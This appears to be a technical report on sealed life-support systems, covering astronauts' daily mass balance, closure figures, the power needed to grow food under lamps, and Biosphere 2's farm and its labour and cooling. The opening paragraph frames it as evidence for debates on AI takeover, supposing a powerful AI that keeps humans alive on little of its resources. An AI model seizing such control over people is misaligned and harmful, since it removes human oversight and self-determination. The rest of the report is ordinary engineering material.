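# Closed life-support experiments and the minimum cost of keeping humans alive

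## What a person needs each day and what a sealed system must recycle

A closed ecological life-support system is a sealed habitat that recycles air, water, waste and some of the food for the people inside, while energy enters and heat leaves. Space agencies, universities and a few private groups have built such systems since the 1960s, mostly to prepare for long stays on the Moon or Mars. Their records also bear on how few resources a very powerful agent could use to keep people alive if it had some small reason to do so. This question comes up in debates on AI takeover, where some people argue that a powerful AI could keep some or all humans alive with almost none of its resources.

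Sealed habitats are the best evidence available of the cost of keeping people alive when nature supplies nothing free. A farmer pays for seed and diesel but gets oxygen, rain and the soil bacteria that break down manure for nothing. In a sealed habitat, somebody has to provide all of these. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* points out that artificial systems also need much more precise control, because they generally lack the large stocks of air, water and soil that absorb most disturbances on Earth. Keeping people alive on a still habitable Earth should therefore cost less than the figures for sealed habitats suggest.

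In the 1920s the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky described greenhouses that would share their air with a crew in space. Experiments began in the 1950s, when Jack Myers and other American researchers grew algae to turn carbon dioxide back into oxygen. In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet researchers at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia sealed crews of two or three people into a facility called BIOS-3 with wheat and vegetables. NASA started its own crop programme around 1980, and the European Space Agency began its recycling project, MELiSSA, later that decade. From 1991 to 1993 eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a glass enclosure in the Arizona desert. NASA's Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project ran from 1995 to 1997 and supplied many lessons for the International Space Station, according to *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization*. The station recycles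 most of its air and water but gets its food from Earth. More recently, crews at Beihang University in Beijing have lived in Yuegong-1, or Lunar Palace 1. *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* describes an experiment there in which the crew grew more than 35 kinds of crops.

### One person's daily balance

Someone whose weight is steady puts out the same mass each day as he or she takes in. NASA publishes planning figures for both sides of this account in its *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document*, which Ewert, Chen and Powell revised in 2022. Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues (2023), in *Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO*, drew on that revision for their own list of rates. For an astronaut of 82 kg on a long mission the account looks like this:

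| In | kg per day | Out | kg per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.89 | Carbon dioxide | 1.08 |
| Dry matter in food | 0.80 | Water breathed out and sweated | 3.04 |
| Water in food | 1.26 | Urine | 1.46 |
| Drinking water | 2.79 | Faeces | 0.12 |
| | | Skin, hair and other losses | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **5.74** | **Total** | **5.74** |

The two food rows in the table show what astronauts eat, which is less than NASA ships. NASA ships about 0.98 kg of dry matter a day and as much water again, and the crew adds another half kilogram of water when preparing the food. The table leaves out the allowances that Ewert and Stromgren (2019), in *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions*, make for unopened packages and food that sticks to the wrapper. Nearly half a kilogram more water leaves the body than enters it, because the body makes water when it oxidises food.

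The table gives cautious figures for a fairly large man who exercises for 90 minutes a day, as astronauts must to stay fit in weightlessness. Body size alone makes a large difference. Lynch and colleagues put drinking water at 1.78 kg a day for a very small astronaut and 3.89 kg for a very large one, and carbon dioxide output at 0.74 and 1.31 kg. A less active person in normal gravity would need less than the table shows.

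Estimates of daily needs differ most on washing. The space station has no shower or laundry, so the allowance there is 0.4 kg of water a day for hygiene and 0.3 kg for flushing. The National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* reproduces NASA's 1990 design values for Space Station Freedom, the forerunner of the present station, which total 31.0 kg of inputs per person per day. Of that, clothes washing takes 12.47 kg, showers and dishes take 5.44 kg each, and dry food accounts for 0.62 kg. The amount of waste water to be cleaned varies similarly. Anderson, Ewert and Keener (2018), in an earlier edition of the *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document*, list 3.77 kg per person per day for the space station and more than 29 kg for a mature base on another planet. Most of that difference is for comfort and cleanliness, so an agent interested only in survival could do without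 much of it.

### Metabolic power

A person's daily food energy can be expressed in watts, like the power of a lamp or a pump. One kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a person who eats 2,000 kcal a day uses about 97 watts, and one who eats 2,650 kcal uses about 128 watts. This rate is called metabolic power, and 100 watts is a convenient round figure for an adult.

Astronauts use somewhat more energy. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)*, a 2023 technical brief, sets the average diet at 3,035 kcal a day, or 147 watts. Ewert, Downs and Keener (2021) report in *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions* that, for the Space Shuttle, NASA assumed an average of 131 watts over the day and 88 watts during sleep. They put hard aerobic exercise at nearly 970 watts. In NASA's worked example, two hours of exercise raise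 a 75 kg person's daily oxygen use from 0.77 to 1.08 kg.

Practically all of this energy ends up as heat. Anderson and colleagues put body heat at 12 megajoules per person per day, of which 7.35 warm the surroundings directly and 4.65 leave the body in evaporated water. A habitat that took in energy without releasing heat would soon be too hot to live in, so life support must remove heat as well as supply oxygen.

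Matter and energy thus behave differently in a sealed system. In simplified form, the body combines carbohydrate with oxygen and releases carbon dioxide, water and energy:

CH₂O + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O + energy

Plants use light energy to reverse this reaction. The same carbon and oxygen atoms can cycle indefinitely, but the system needs fresh energy from outside because the body gives energy off as heat, at too low a temperature to drive the reverse reaction. On Earth, the Sun supplies this energy.

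### Two kinds of recycling

Physicochemical recycling uses machines such as filters, stills and electrolysers. The space station's oxygen supply is a good illustration. An electrolyser splits 1 kg of water into 0.889 kg of oxygen, about what one astronaut needs for a day, and 0.111 kg of hydrogen. A second machine, the Sabatier reactor, combines the hydrogen with carbon dioxide that the crew has breathed out:

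4 H₂ + CO₂ → 2 H₂O + CH₄

Half of the hydrogen leaves in the methane (CH₄), so the hydrogen runs out while much of the carbon dioxide remains. Ewert and Stromgren calculate that the reactor returns 0.47 kg of water per person per day, a little under half of what the electrolyser split. The station vents the methane and leftover carbon dioxide into space, so their carbon, which came aboard as food, can't be made into food again.

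Bioregenerative systems use living things for recycling. *Plant and microbial science and technology as cornerstones to Bioregenerative Life Support* divides these systems into producers (plants, algae and some bacteria), consumers (the crew) and degraders, the microbes that break waste down into nutrients for the producers. A crop takes up carbon dioxide, releases oxygen and gives off water vapour that condenses as nearly clean water, and part of it is edible. Operators can also control a crop to some extent. In the Lunar-Mars project, a stand of wheat supplied one person's oxygen for 15 days, and the experimenters adjusted its rate of photosynthesis by changing the light and the inflow of carbon dioxide.

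Even with plants, a sealed system can regenerate a crew's air more easily than it can grow all their food. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports a four-person test in which the system regenerated all of the oxygen and about 99% of the water but produced only about 70% of the food. Plants release oxygen while growing stems and roots as well as grain, so a farm can supply all the oxygen a crew needs before it can supply all their food. But if the crew later burns or composts the straw to recover its carbon and minerals, that uses up oxygen.

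### Closure and how it misleads

At one extreme a crew can bring along everything it will consume, which engineers call an open loop. At the other it regenerates everything. Most real systems fall in between, the space station among them, with its partial recovery of oxygen and water, as *Complexity Evaluation of an Environmental Control and Life-Support System* notes. The usual measure of where a system stands is closure, the share of the mass the occupants consume that the system regenerates inside:

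closure = mass regenerated inside ÷ mass consumed

The trouble is that water makes up nearly all of the mass. Suppose a habitat meets the Freedom allowance of 31 kg a day, regenerates all of its oxygen and 96% of its water, and grows half of its food:

| | Consumed (kg per day) | Regenerated inside | Brought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, including water in food | 29.56 | 28.38 | 1.18 |
| Oxygen | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
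| Dry food | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| **Total** | **31.01** | **29.52** | **1.49** |

Closure is 29.52 ÷ 31.01, or 95%. Yet the occupants would starve without deliveries of half their food, about 113 kg of dry food per person per year. If they stopped farming and imported all their food, closure would fall only to 94%. If we count only oxygen and dry food, not water, closure for the habitat that grows half its food is 79%.

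Washing also raises the closure figure. At the same three recovery rates, closure falls to 90% for the leaner account of 5.74 kg a day, which excludes showers and laundry, even though the farm still covers half the diet. Throwing away the solids in urine and faeces would barely lower the figure, because they weigh about 0.09 kg a day, 0.3% of the Freedom total. But they carry nearly all of the nitrogen and potassium that a person excretes, so the habitat's crops would run short of nutrients unless someone kept sending fertiliser.

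Even a water loop that looks complete can depend on imported food. For a habitat like the space station, Ewert and Stromgren find 5.33 kg of recycled water available per person per day against a need of 5.03 kg, an apparent surplus. But part of that supply enters the habitat in food and wet wipes, and the body makes some more from the food it burns. The calculation also leaves out leaks, spacewalks and the water lost while a processor is down for maintenance, and in practice the station has still needed deliveries. A closure figure is therefore of little use without a statement of whether it covers food and minerals or mostly water.

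### Four costs and three minimums

Closure is a poor guide to how much a system needs, so it is better to count the area, energy, equipment and upkeep it uses. Area is the ground a habitat occupies, which can be much smaller than the planted area if the crops stand on stacked shelves. Energy is mainly electricity for lamps, pumps and cooling, and can be compared across systems as average watts per occupant. Equipment covers the shell and the machines. Upkeep is the labour, spare parts, replenished materials and outside decisions that keep a system running.

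A designer can often reduce one requirement by increasing another. For example, lamps and shelves save land but use electricity. Upkeep is the easiest of the four requirements to underestimate. Anderson and colleagues warn that growing, processing and cooking food and disposing of its waste may take very large amounts of crew time. It is debatable whether an outside agent should count that labour, since the occupants would do it themselves, but they must be fit, trained and willing. Upkeep also requires spare parts. An illustrative curve from Lynch and colleagues shows the mass of spares rising as planners demand a higher probability that the stock will last, so a habitat's upkeep depends partly on how much risk of death its operator accepts.

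"Minimum cost" can mean several things, the lowest of which is the physical limit on energy. A body releases about 100 watts in turning food and oxygen into carbon dioxide and water, and any process that turns them back must supply at least that much power. The minimum area, equipment and upkeep are harder to derive.

The next estimate comes from the best design on paper. The designer assumes particular lamps, crops or machines and calculates what they would need. Such estimates can be far above the physical limit. In the 1960s, studies of algae under electric light estimated that making one person's oxygen would take roughly 10 to 100 kilowatts, a hundred to a thousand times metabolic power. Estimates can also be too low if the designer leaves out losses and breakdowns.

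The third sense is the best system that anyone has yet run with people inside. The resources it uses have been measured, including those that nobody planned for. An agent at least as capable as today's engineers could copy such a system, so the agent would need no more resources than the system used, though at least as much as the physical limit. This upper bound is only as reliable as the record behind it. Biosphere 2's first crew stayed two years, and no group has yet spent a lifetime in a sealed habitat.

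## How much light and electricity it takes to grow one person's food

A person who uses 100 watts of metabolic power needs several thousand watts of electricity to live on food grown under lamps. Lamps turn some of the electricity into light that plants can use, plants store some of that light as dry matter, and people can eat only part of the plant. Suppose half of the electricity becomes usable light, the plants store 5% of that light, and half of what they store is edible. Then 1.25% of the electricity ends up as food, and producing 100 watts of food energy takes 8 kilowatts of electricity.

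Plant scientists count light in moles of photons (one mole is about 6 × 10²³ of them), because the number of photons a leaf absorbs matters more for growth than the energy they carry. They rate lamps in micromoles of photons per joule of electricity and crops in grams of dry matter per mole of photons. The edible share of the dry matter is the harvest index. With these three figures, the electricity needed is:

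electricity per day = edible dry matter per day ÷ (harvest index × grams per mole × moles per joule)

### A farm on the Moon

In *Study of the Lunar Farming System*, Miyajima calculates the light and electricity needed for a farm that would feed six people, as part of a study for the Japanese space agency, JAXA. Eight crops give each person 2,438 kcal a day, or 118 watts, and 50 g of animal protein from Earth brings the daily diet to about 2,650 kcal. Rice and soybeans supply 85% of the plant calories and take up 65 of the 80 m² of planted area per person.

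For each person the crops must make 562 g of edible dry matter a day, along with 498 g of stems, leaves and roots. Together these come to 1,060 g, which the text misprints as 1,090 g. The rest of the calculation runs as follows:

- At 0.4 g of dry matter per mole of photons, the crops need 2,651 moles of photons a day.
- At 1.66 micromoles per joule, the lamps use 1.6 million kJ of electricity a day to produce them.
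- Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that averages 18.5 kW per person.

About 0.6% of this electricity becomes food. Miyajima's much higher figure, 44.4 kW, is the peak load while the lamps are on. Miyajima states that the lamps run for eight hours a day but divides their daily energy by 36,000 seconds, which is ten hours. Eight hours would give a peak of 55.4 kW, which matches the lamp power per square metre in the design's equipment table. The daily energy is the same either way, so the average remains 18.5 kW.

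### Better lamps

The lamps in Miyajima's lunar design are out of date. *From physics to fixtures to food* (Kusuma, Pattison and Bugbee, 2020) reports that the best LED fixtures produced 1.7 micromoles per joule in 2014 and between 2.5 and 3.0 by 2020. A current fixture produces 2.8 to 3.3, depending on its colour mix, according to LEDinside's *Fluence Next-Generation VYPR 4 Top Light Now Shipping to Global Cannabis Cultivators*. Even ordinary fixtures are now more efficient than the lunar design's lamps. In July 2025 the American engineering society ASHRAE (2025) raised its minimum for large indoor farms to 2.5, which more than three quarters of the products on the main industry list already exceeded.

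At 3.3 micromoles per joule, the lunar farm's lamps would draw an average of 9.3 kW per person, half the original figure. Kusuma and colleagues found that red LEDs already turn 81% of their electricity into light and blue ones 93%, which leaves less room for further gains. Red is still the better choice for crops, because a red photon carries less energy and so red LEDs produce more photons per joule (4.5 micromoles, against 3.5 for blue). But Harbinson and Taylor (2025), in *Food for thought*, write that under pure red light, crops' leaf pores stop responding and their photosynthesis suffers, though a little blue light prevents this.

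A fixture produces less light than its LEDs could under ideal conditions. The power supply wastes 5 to 15% of the electricity, heat makes the LEDs less efficient, and a protective cover blocks about 8% of the light. Kusuma and colleagues calculate that a typical fixture delivers about two thirds of its LEDs' rated output and a very good one 93%, which would make 4.1 micromoles per joule possible with a mix of red and blue. At that efficiency, the lunar farm would need 7.5 kW per person. Even a perfect lamp that gave only red light could not exceed about 5.5 micromoles per joule.

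LEDs are most efficient at low current, but each one then gives less light, so an efficient farm has to buy more of them. A typical fixture dims to 70% of its original output after 50,000 hours, or about seven years at 20 hours a day, and its power supply often fails sooner.

### Better crops

The lunar design's 0.4 g of dry matter per mole is also far below what researchers have measured in good conditions. For *Exploring the Limits of Crop Productivity* (1988), Bugbee and Salisbury grew wheat in chambers at Utah State University with NASA's support, and tried to remove every limit on growth except light. They hung the roots in a flowing nutrient solution, kept carbon dioxide at about three times today's outdoor level, and planted 2,000 seeds per square metre, at least four times the usual field density.

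The brightest lamps gave the wheat 150 moles of photons per square metre per day, about three times what a field normally receives. Under them, the wheat added 138 g of dry matter per square metre per day, averaged over its 79-day life, and 60 g of that was grain. Bugbee and Salisbury put the best season-long growth of similar crops outdoors at about 15 g per square metre per day.

At 4 kcal per gram of dry grain, supplying the same 2,438 kcal as Miyajima's crops would take 610 g of wheat a day. That much wheat would grow on about 10 m², an eighth of the lunar farm's planted area. The electricity saving is much smaller, because each square metre receives four and a half times as much light. The wheat needs about 1,520 moles of photons a day, compared with 2,651 for the lunar crops. Current lamps would use 5.3 kW to light the wheat.

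Dimmer light would save more electricity but use more area. Leaves use photons most efficiently in dim light. In brighter light, photosynthesis can't keep up and the leaves turn a larger share of the energy into heat. In the Utah chambers, wheat stored over 10% of the energy in photosynthetic light when the light was dim and 7% when it was brightest. If we assume that wheat stores 10% at the lowest light level tested in the 79-day trial (35 moles of photons per square metre per day) and has a harvest index of 41%, one person's wheat needs 35 m² and 4.3 kW.

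Bugbee and Salisbury cite Soviet reports of 5 kg of wheat per square metre in 65 days under extremely intense light, about 520 moles per square metre per day. At that yield, growing one person's food would take only 8 m² but about 14 kW of electricity, even with current lamps. The Soviet reports left out the total plant mass, so Bugbee and Salisbury could not fully assess the result. Still, it suggests little reason to use much more light than the Utah trials did unless space is extremely scarce.

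The table compares these cases, all with plants supplying 2,438 kcal a day. "Original" lamps give 1.66 micromoles per joule and "current" lamps give 3.3.

| Crops | Lamps | Edible g per mole | Planted area (m²) | Average lamp power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar farm | Original | 0.21 | 80 | 18.5 |
| Lunar farm | Current | 0.21 | 80 | 9.3 |
| Wheat, bright light | Original | 0.40 | 10 | 10.6 |
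| Wheat, bright light | Current | 0.40 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Wheat, dim light | Current | 0.50 | 35 | 4.3 |

The wheat figures are probably somewhat optimistic for a sealed habitat. Bugbee and Salisbury harvested the centres of small plots and left out plots where seeds had germinated badly. They also replaced the air in the chambers at least every five minutes, partly to keep any gases from the plants from building up, which would be impossible in a sealed habitat. Wheat alone is also a poor diet. Adding soybeans or another oil crop would raise the total light needed, because plants need more light to make a gram of oil than a gram of starch.

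### Why one estimate reaches 50 kilowatts

In the lunar example, the lamps and the crops affect electricity use about equally. Replacing the lamps halves it, and replacing the crops with brightly lit wheat cuts it by a little over 40%. Across published estimates, however, the crops make a far larger difference, because authors disagree much more about crops than about lamps.

In *Dark Food*, Nord and Bryson (2022) assume that a person's body uses 100 watts and that crops turn 0.5% of photosynthetic light into food. At that efficiency, each person needs 20 kW of light, which they call a physical minimum. Including LED losses and the power for pressurisation, heating and pumps, they estimate about 50 kW of electricity. They use this estimate to argue for growing bacteria instead of crops.

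The result is so high because it assumes that crops convert only 0.5% of the light into food. The lunar farm's crops convert 1.8%, the brightly lit wheat 3.1% and the dimly lit wheat 3.9%. At 3.1%, feeding a 100-watt body would take only 3.2 kW of light. Nord and Bryson take the 0.5% from a comparison of photosynthesis with solar panels and describe it as typical of crops. It may be reasonable for an average field, but it does not give the physical minimum of light needed, since wheat in a chamber has been about six times as efficient.

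Their allowance for everything besides light is harder to follow. Later in the paper they assume LEDs that are 80% efficient, so the 20 kW of light would take 25 kW of electricity. That leaves another 25 kW for the remaining equipment, yet in the same passage they exclude pumps and heating from the calculation because these should be secondary.

Working farms do considerably worse than the Utah wheat. In *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations*, Lovat, Noor and Milo (2025) collected 19 studies of vertical farms, which grow crops indoors on stacked shelves. The studies covered commercial farms, small test sites and models. The median farm turned about 1% of its electricity into food energy, with a range of 0.4 to 1.9%. One commercial farm used about 5 million kWh a year to grow 500,000 kg of lettuce, or 10 kWh per kilogram, and a person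 living on that lettuce would have to eat 20 kg a day.

At 1% efficiency, the lunar farm's 118 watts of plant food would take about 12 kW of electricity. Grain would probably need more, since people can eat nearly all of a lettuce but only about half of a wheat plant. Lovat and colleagues estimate that this difference alone would make wheat about half as efficient as lettuce, so an ordinary commercial farm would need about 24 kW to grow it. Nord and Bryson's 25 kW for lighting is therefore a fair guess at what a mediocre farm would use, though their reasoning does not establish a minimum. The Utah wheat under current lamps would convert 2.2% of the lamps' electricity into food, slightly better than any farm in the survey, but that figure excludes pumps and cooling.

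### Pumps, air and heat

Almost all the electricity the lamps use becomes heat inside the farm. The lunar crops store about 19 MJ a day in their dry matter, just over 1% of the 1,597 MJ that the lamps use. Miyajima sets the lighting's heat load at 20% of lamp power, based on data from an indoor farm. That could be a fair estimate of the electricity a cooling plant draws, since refrigeration can move several joules of heat with one joule of electricity. But the heat itself is much greater, and a lunar farm would need radiators large enough to get rid of all of it.

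Much of the heat leaves the plants as water vapour. Bugbee and Salisbury designed their nutrient solution assuming that wheat gives off 200 kg of water for every kilogram of dry matter it makes. At that rate, the lunar crops would release about 210 kg of water a day for each person they feed, compared with about 3 kg that the person breathes out and sweats. Evaporating that much water takes about 6 kW, a third of the original lamp power, and the farm has to condense it all or the air would soon be nearly saturated. Harbinson and Taylor warn that damp air encourages fungal disease and slows the movement of calcium through the plant. They add that no general rule gives the energy needed to dry the air, because it depends on the crop, the ventilation and the carbon dioxide level. Plants release less water when there is more carbon dioxide, because their leaves keep their pores partly closed.

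Miyajima's design allows 0.26 kW per square metre of floor for everything except the lamps. For the lunar farm, that is 18 kW per person with the rice and soybeans in a single layer, or 7 kW with them on three shelves. If the equipment ran all day, the whole farm would average 26 to 37 kW. The saving from stacking is doubtful because the plants on every shelf give off heat and vapour. The same allowance would add 2.6 kW for the 10 m² of brightly lit wheat, bringing its total to about 8 kW. The true figure is probably higher, since each square metre of that wheat receives more than twice as much lamp power as the lunar crops.

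Estimates of the power needed to move air and water vary even more than those for light. In *Electrical Requirements for a Spectrum of Multi-Stage Space Farms*, Meyer (2023) calculates worst-case totals from 1 to 117 kW per person for a settlement of 100 people. The lowest figure is for an early settlement whose farm is still under construction, and the highest is for one that grows a surplus. In most of Meyer's scenarios, pumps and fans use more electricity than the lamps, even though the lamps are always on. But Meyer scales up from small commercial pumps, and the choice of pump strongly affects the result. Forcing air into a tank of liquid takes about 150 times as much power in these calculations as moving the same mass of air with a greenhouse fan, so avoiding it wherever possible would save electricity.

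### The ceiling of photosynthesis

A leaf needs at least eight photons to build one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar. From this, Harbinson and Taylor estimate that photosynthesis can store at most about 35% of the energy in red light. At that rate, growing 118 watts of food would take about 340 watts of electricity if the lamps wasted no energy and the plants were entirely edible and burned none of their own sugar. A real crop would need far more.

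Even single leaves do worse in practice, needing about eleven photons per molecule of carbon dioxide in the best measurements, which were made in dim light with photorespiration suppressed. Photorespiration is a wasteful side reaction in which the enzyme that normally captures carbon dioxide picks up oxygen instead. Preventing it makes leaves about 50% more efficient under typical conditions, and growers can mostly do this by adding carbon dioxide to the air.

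Bugbee and Salisbury calculated a ceiling for a whole crop. They assumed that it needs 13 photons per molecule, absorbs 95% of the light, keeps 75% of the carbon it captures and is 40% carbon by dry weight:

(1 ÷ 13) × 0.95 × 0.75 × 12 g ÷ 0.40 = 1.64 g of dry matter per mole of photons

The ceiling of 1.64 g per mole is equivalent to storing 13% of the energy in photosynthetic light. Their best wheat reached 0.92 g per mole in bright light and about 1.2 g in dim light, so yields can improve by less than a factor of two. At the ceiling, with a harvest index of 44% and the best lamps that Kusuma and colleagues think achievable, one person's plant food would need 2.4 kW. Lovat and colleagues suggest that crops could turn as much as 10% of electricity into food if the lamps wasted nothing, which would reduce the requirement to 1.2 kW.

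Growing one person's food from existing crops under lamps therefore realistically takes at least 1 to 2.5 kW, not counting pumps and cooling. That is 10 to 20 times the power in the food. The best measured wheat, grown under today's lamps, would use two to four times as much as this minimum. Going much below the minimum would require changing the plants or making food without them. A higher harvest index is one obvious target for breeders. Lovat and colleagues expect that re-engineering photosynthesis could take decades.

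Growing wheat under lamps also saves less land than its yields suggest if solar farms supply the electricity. *Light Spectrum, Intensity, and Photoperiod Are Key for Production* cites an estimate by Asseng and colleagues that wheat in ten stacked layers could yield 220 to 600 times the world's average harvest from the same area. That estimate counts only the land under the building. Lovat and colleagues estimate that a solar farm on Earth delivers about 10 watts of electricity per square metre of land, averaged over day, night and weather. At that rate, the lamps over 10 m² of brightly lit wheat would need roughly 500 m² of solar farm.

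## Biosphere 2: land and outside energy per person under sunlight

A sealed farm lit by the Sun would not need the several kilowatts per person that lamps use, but it would need more land and a way to get rid of the Sun's heat. Biosphere 2, near Oracle in southern Arizona, is the largest and longest test of such a farm with people inside. Space Biospheres Ventures, a private company, began designing it in 1984 and finished it in 1991. Greg Stanley and Associates (2020) put the cost at around $200 million, or $25 million for each of the first eight residents.

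The first crew lived inside from 26 September 1991 to 26 September 1993. A second crew, of seven people, entered in March 1994 for a planned ten and a half months, but new managers took over and ended the run in September, after six months. The founders had hoped for a century of experiments, according to Allen, Nelson and Alling in *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics*.

The building is a steel frame covered with about 16,000 m² of laminated glass, and a stainless steel liner seals it from the ground. It exchanged only about 10% of its air with the outside each year, as Dempster (1999), in *Biosphere 2 engineering design*, reports. Air expands as it warms, which would have burst a rigid building this airtight, so the designers connected it to two large chambers, called lungs, whose flexible roofs rise and fall. Nelson, Burgess and colleagues (1993), in *Using a Closed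 Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere*, list the areas of each part:

| Part | Area (m²) | Per person, crew of eight (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | 2,000 | 250 |
| Living quarters | 1,000 | 125 |
| Rainforest | 2,000 | 250 |
| Savannah, marsh and ocean | 2,500 | 313 |
| Desert | 1,400 | 175 |
| Two lungs | 3,600 | 450 |
| **Total** | **12,500** | **1,563** |

The farm took up only 16% of the sealed area. Nearly half of the sealed area held wild biomes, communities of plants and animals modelled on natural ones, including a coral reef.

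### What the farm produced

The designers tried hydroponics but chose soil because it made nutrients from waste easier to recycle. The crew replanted most of the 18 field plots three or four times a year and kept goats, chickens, fish and, for the first year, pigs. Two crew members published the harvest records in *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996). Silverstone managed the food supply and weighed each day's allotment before the cook received it.

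Each person ate an average of 2,216 kcal a day (107 watts), with 73 g of protein and 32 g of fat. The farm produced 1,823 kcal of this, or 82%, which the published accounts round to 80 or 81%. Sweet potatoes supplied 494 kcal, grains 382 and bananas 220. The area needed to feed one person fully is therefore:

(2,000 m² ÷ 8 people) ÷ 0.81 = 309 m²

The 2,000 m² includes the animal pens. The hall that housed the farm measured 41 by 54 m, or about 2,200 m², which raises the area needed to roughly 340 m² per person. Both results are based on the crew's lean diet, on which everyone lost weight in the first six months. At the same yields, the 2,650 kcal diet of Miyajima's lunar farm would need about 360 m² per person.

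Stored food made up most of the shortfall. When the doors closed, the crew had about three months' supply that the farm had already grown, enough for an eighth of their meals over two years. Without it, they would have had to eat less or bring in food from outside.

*Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (Allen and Nelson, 1999) reports that the second crew did better, growing all the food they needed. The seven people had 2,000 m², or 286 m² each, close to the estimate from the first crew. This is only weak support for that estimate, because the second crew lived there from March to September and never faced a winter. They also had lamps and extra planting space in the basement, which workers had added between the two runs.

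### Light, pests and labour

Low light limited the harvest more than anything else. The glass and steel frame blocked at least half of the sunlight, so crops received an average of about 20 moles of photons per square metre per day, compared with 40 outdoors. Around the winter solstice the average fell below 12, and on cloudy days below 5. Both winters were unusually cloudy, and January and February of 1993 were 20% darker than the same months of 1992.

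Three wheat crops show how much this mattered:

| Average light (moles per m² per day) | Total light over the crop (moles per m²) | Grain (kg per m²) | Grain per mole (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 679 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10.5 | 1,534 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 16.4 | 2,022 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Even the best of these crops produced less than a third of the 0.40 g per mole that Bugbee and Salisbury's brightly lit wheat produced in Utah. The Utah wheat also received nine times as much light each day. Besides getting less light, the Biosphere 2 wheat suffered from root disease in the second year and grew poorly if the air became too warm.

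The whole farm covered 250 m² per person and received 20 moles of photons per square metre a day, or 5,000 moles per person a day. A mole of photons from sunlight carries about 0.22 MJ, so this is nearly 13 kW of photosynthetic light per person. The farm turned this into 88 watts of food, an efficiency of 0.7%. That is not far above the 0.5% that Nord and Bryson assume for crops in general, and well below the 1.8% in Miyajima's design. Some of the light fell on pens and fodder plants, which lowers the figure.

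The designers left lamps out of the first run to avoid buying more than the farm needed. According to Dempster, the lamps they added later supplied about 5 moles of photons per square metre per day and noticeably improved the winter crops. Today's lamps could supply that much light to the whole farm with about 35 kW, or 4.4 kW for each of the eight people.

Pests also reduced the harvest. The crew couldn't spray ordinary pesticides because the poison would have stayed in their small supply of air and water. Broad mites, which seldom trouble field crops, thrived in the greenhouse and severely damaged potatoes, beans and peppers. Cockroaches ate the ripening sorghum. The crew washed leaves, sprayed soap and sulphur, and switched to crops that the mites left alone, such as hyacinth beans. They also released several species of predatory mites and, in the second year, a wasp that attacks cockroach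 eggs. None of these brought the pests under lasting control.

Growing, processing and cooking food took about 45% of the crew's working time. Allen and Nelson include a breakdown for September 1992 to May 1993, when each person worked an average of 66 hours a week:

| Task | Share of time | Hours per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and food processing | 25% | 16.5 |
| Cooking and cleaning up | 10% | 6.6 |
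| Farm animals | 9% | 5.9 |
| Wild biomes | 11% | 7.3 |
| Maintenance and repairs | 10% | 6.6 |
| Everything else | 35% | 23.1 |

The animals supplied 142 kcal per person per day. Producing 1,000 kcal of milk, meat and eggs took about six hours of work, four times as much as producing 1,000 kcal from crops. But the animals ate leaves and stalks that people couldn't, and their products were practically the only source of vitamin B12 in the diet. An operator interested only in survival could leave out the animals and supply the vitamin as pills, which the crew took anyway.

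The crew spent less time on machinery than the designers expected. The paper's labour breakdown implies about 53 hours a week for the whole crew, but another passage gives about 30. Neither figure includes the staff who ran the power plant and control room outside. The crew also had a machine shop and a large store of spare parts, enough to rebuild some pumps four times.

### The wild biomes

If the wild biomes were necessary to keep people alive, each person would need closer to 1,600 m² of land than 310 m². The project's aims suggest that the biomes weren't there mainly for life support. Nelson (2018), in *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2*, puts a laboratory for studying ecosystems first among the project's purposes and learning how to build space habitats second. NASA's designers tried to minimise weight and volume, whereas Biosphere 2's designers deliberately included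 more species than they expected to survive.

Still, the wild biomes affected the crew's air. In *Simulation of community metabolism and atmospheric carbon dioxide and oxygen concentrations*, Engel and Odum (1999) used a computer model of the biomes, removing them one at a time. Without the rainforest, both photosynthesis and respiration fell by half. The rainforest produced more oxygen than it used in the long run, but the savannah and marsh may have been net sources of carbon dioxide. The desert could lower carbon dioxide by as much as 2,000 parts per million when light was low. However, Engel and Odum had no measurements of the amount of plant matter on the farm, and they took many of their other values from ecosystems elsewhere. Their results are also specific to this building, since a smaller one with less soil would have had less respiration to offset.

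In winter, the crew watered the desert and savannah so that the plants there would take up carbon dioxide. They also fed some prunings from the wild areas to the goats, so the farm's output depended on slightly more land than its own 2,000 m². The wild wing and the lungs held 72% of the air, which slowed changes in its composition.

None of this means a rainforest is essential. The four-person, 180-day test described earlier regenerated all its oxygen without any wild biomes. Zabel reports in *The Biosphere 2 experiment* that the builders made it possible to separate the air and water of the farm and living quarters from those of the wild wing. Neither crew lived with them separated, so nobody measured how the smaller system would have behaved. By calculation, a farm that fully feeds one person, plus that person's share of the living quarters, would take up about 430 m², excluding the lungs.

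### Cooling a sealed glasshouse

Biosphere 2 couldn't open vents to release excess heat, as an ordinary greenhouse does, without losing its air. Dempster, who directed the project's systems engineering, estimated that without cooling it would reach 65°C on a bright summer day. To control the temperature, a separate energy centre sent cold and hot water through sealed pipes to heat exchangers inside, and large fans blew air across them.

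The system often controlled humidity by cooling air and then reheating it. Air chilled to 4°C can hold only about 5 g of water per kilogram, so the rest condenses, and reheating the air to 18°C brings its relative humidity to about 40%. Both steps used energy, but the process produced 20,000 to 40,000 litres of nearly pure water a day for drinking and irrigation.

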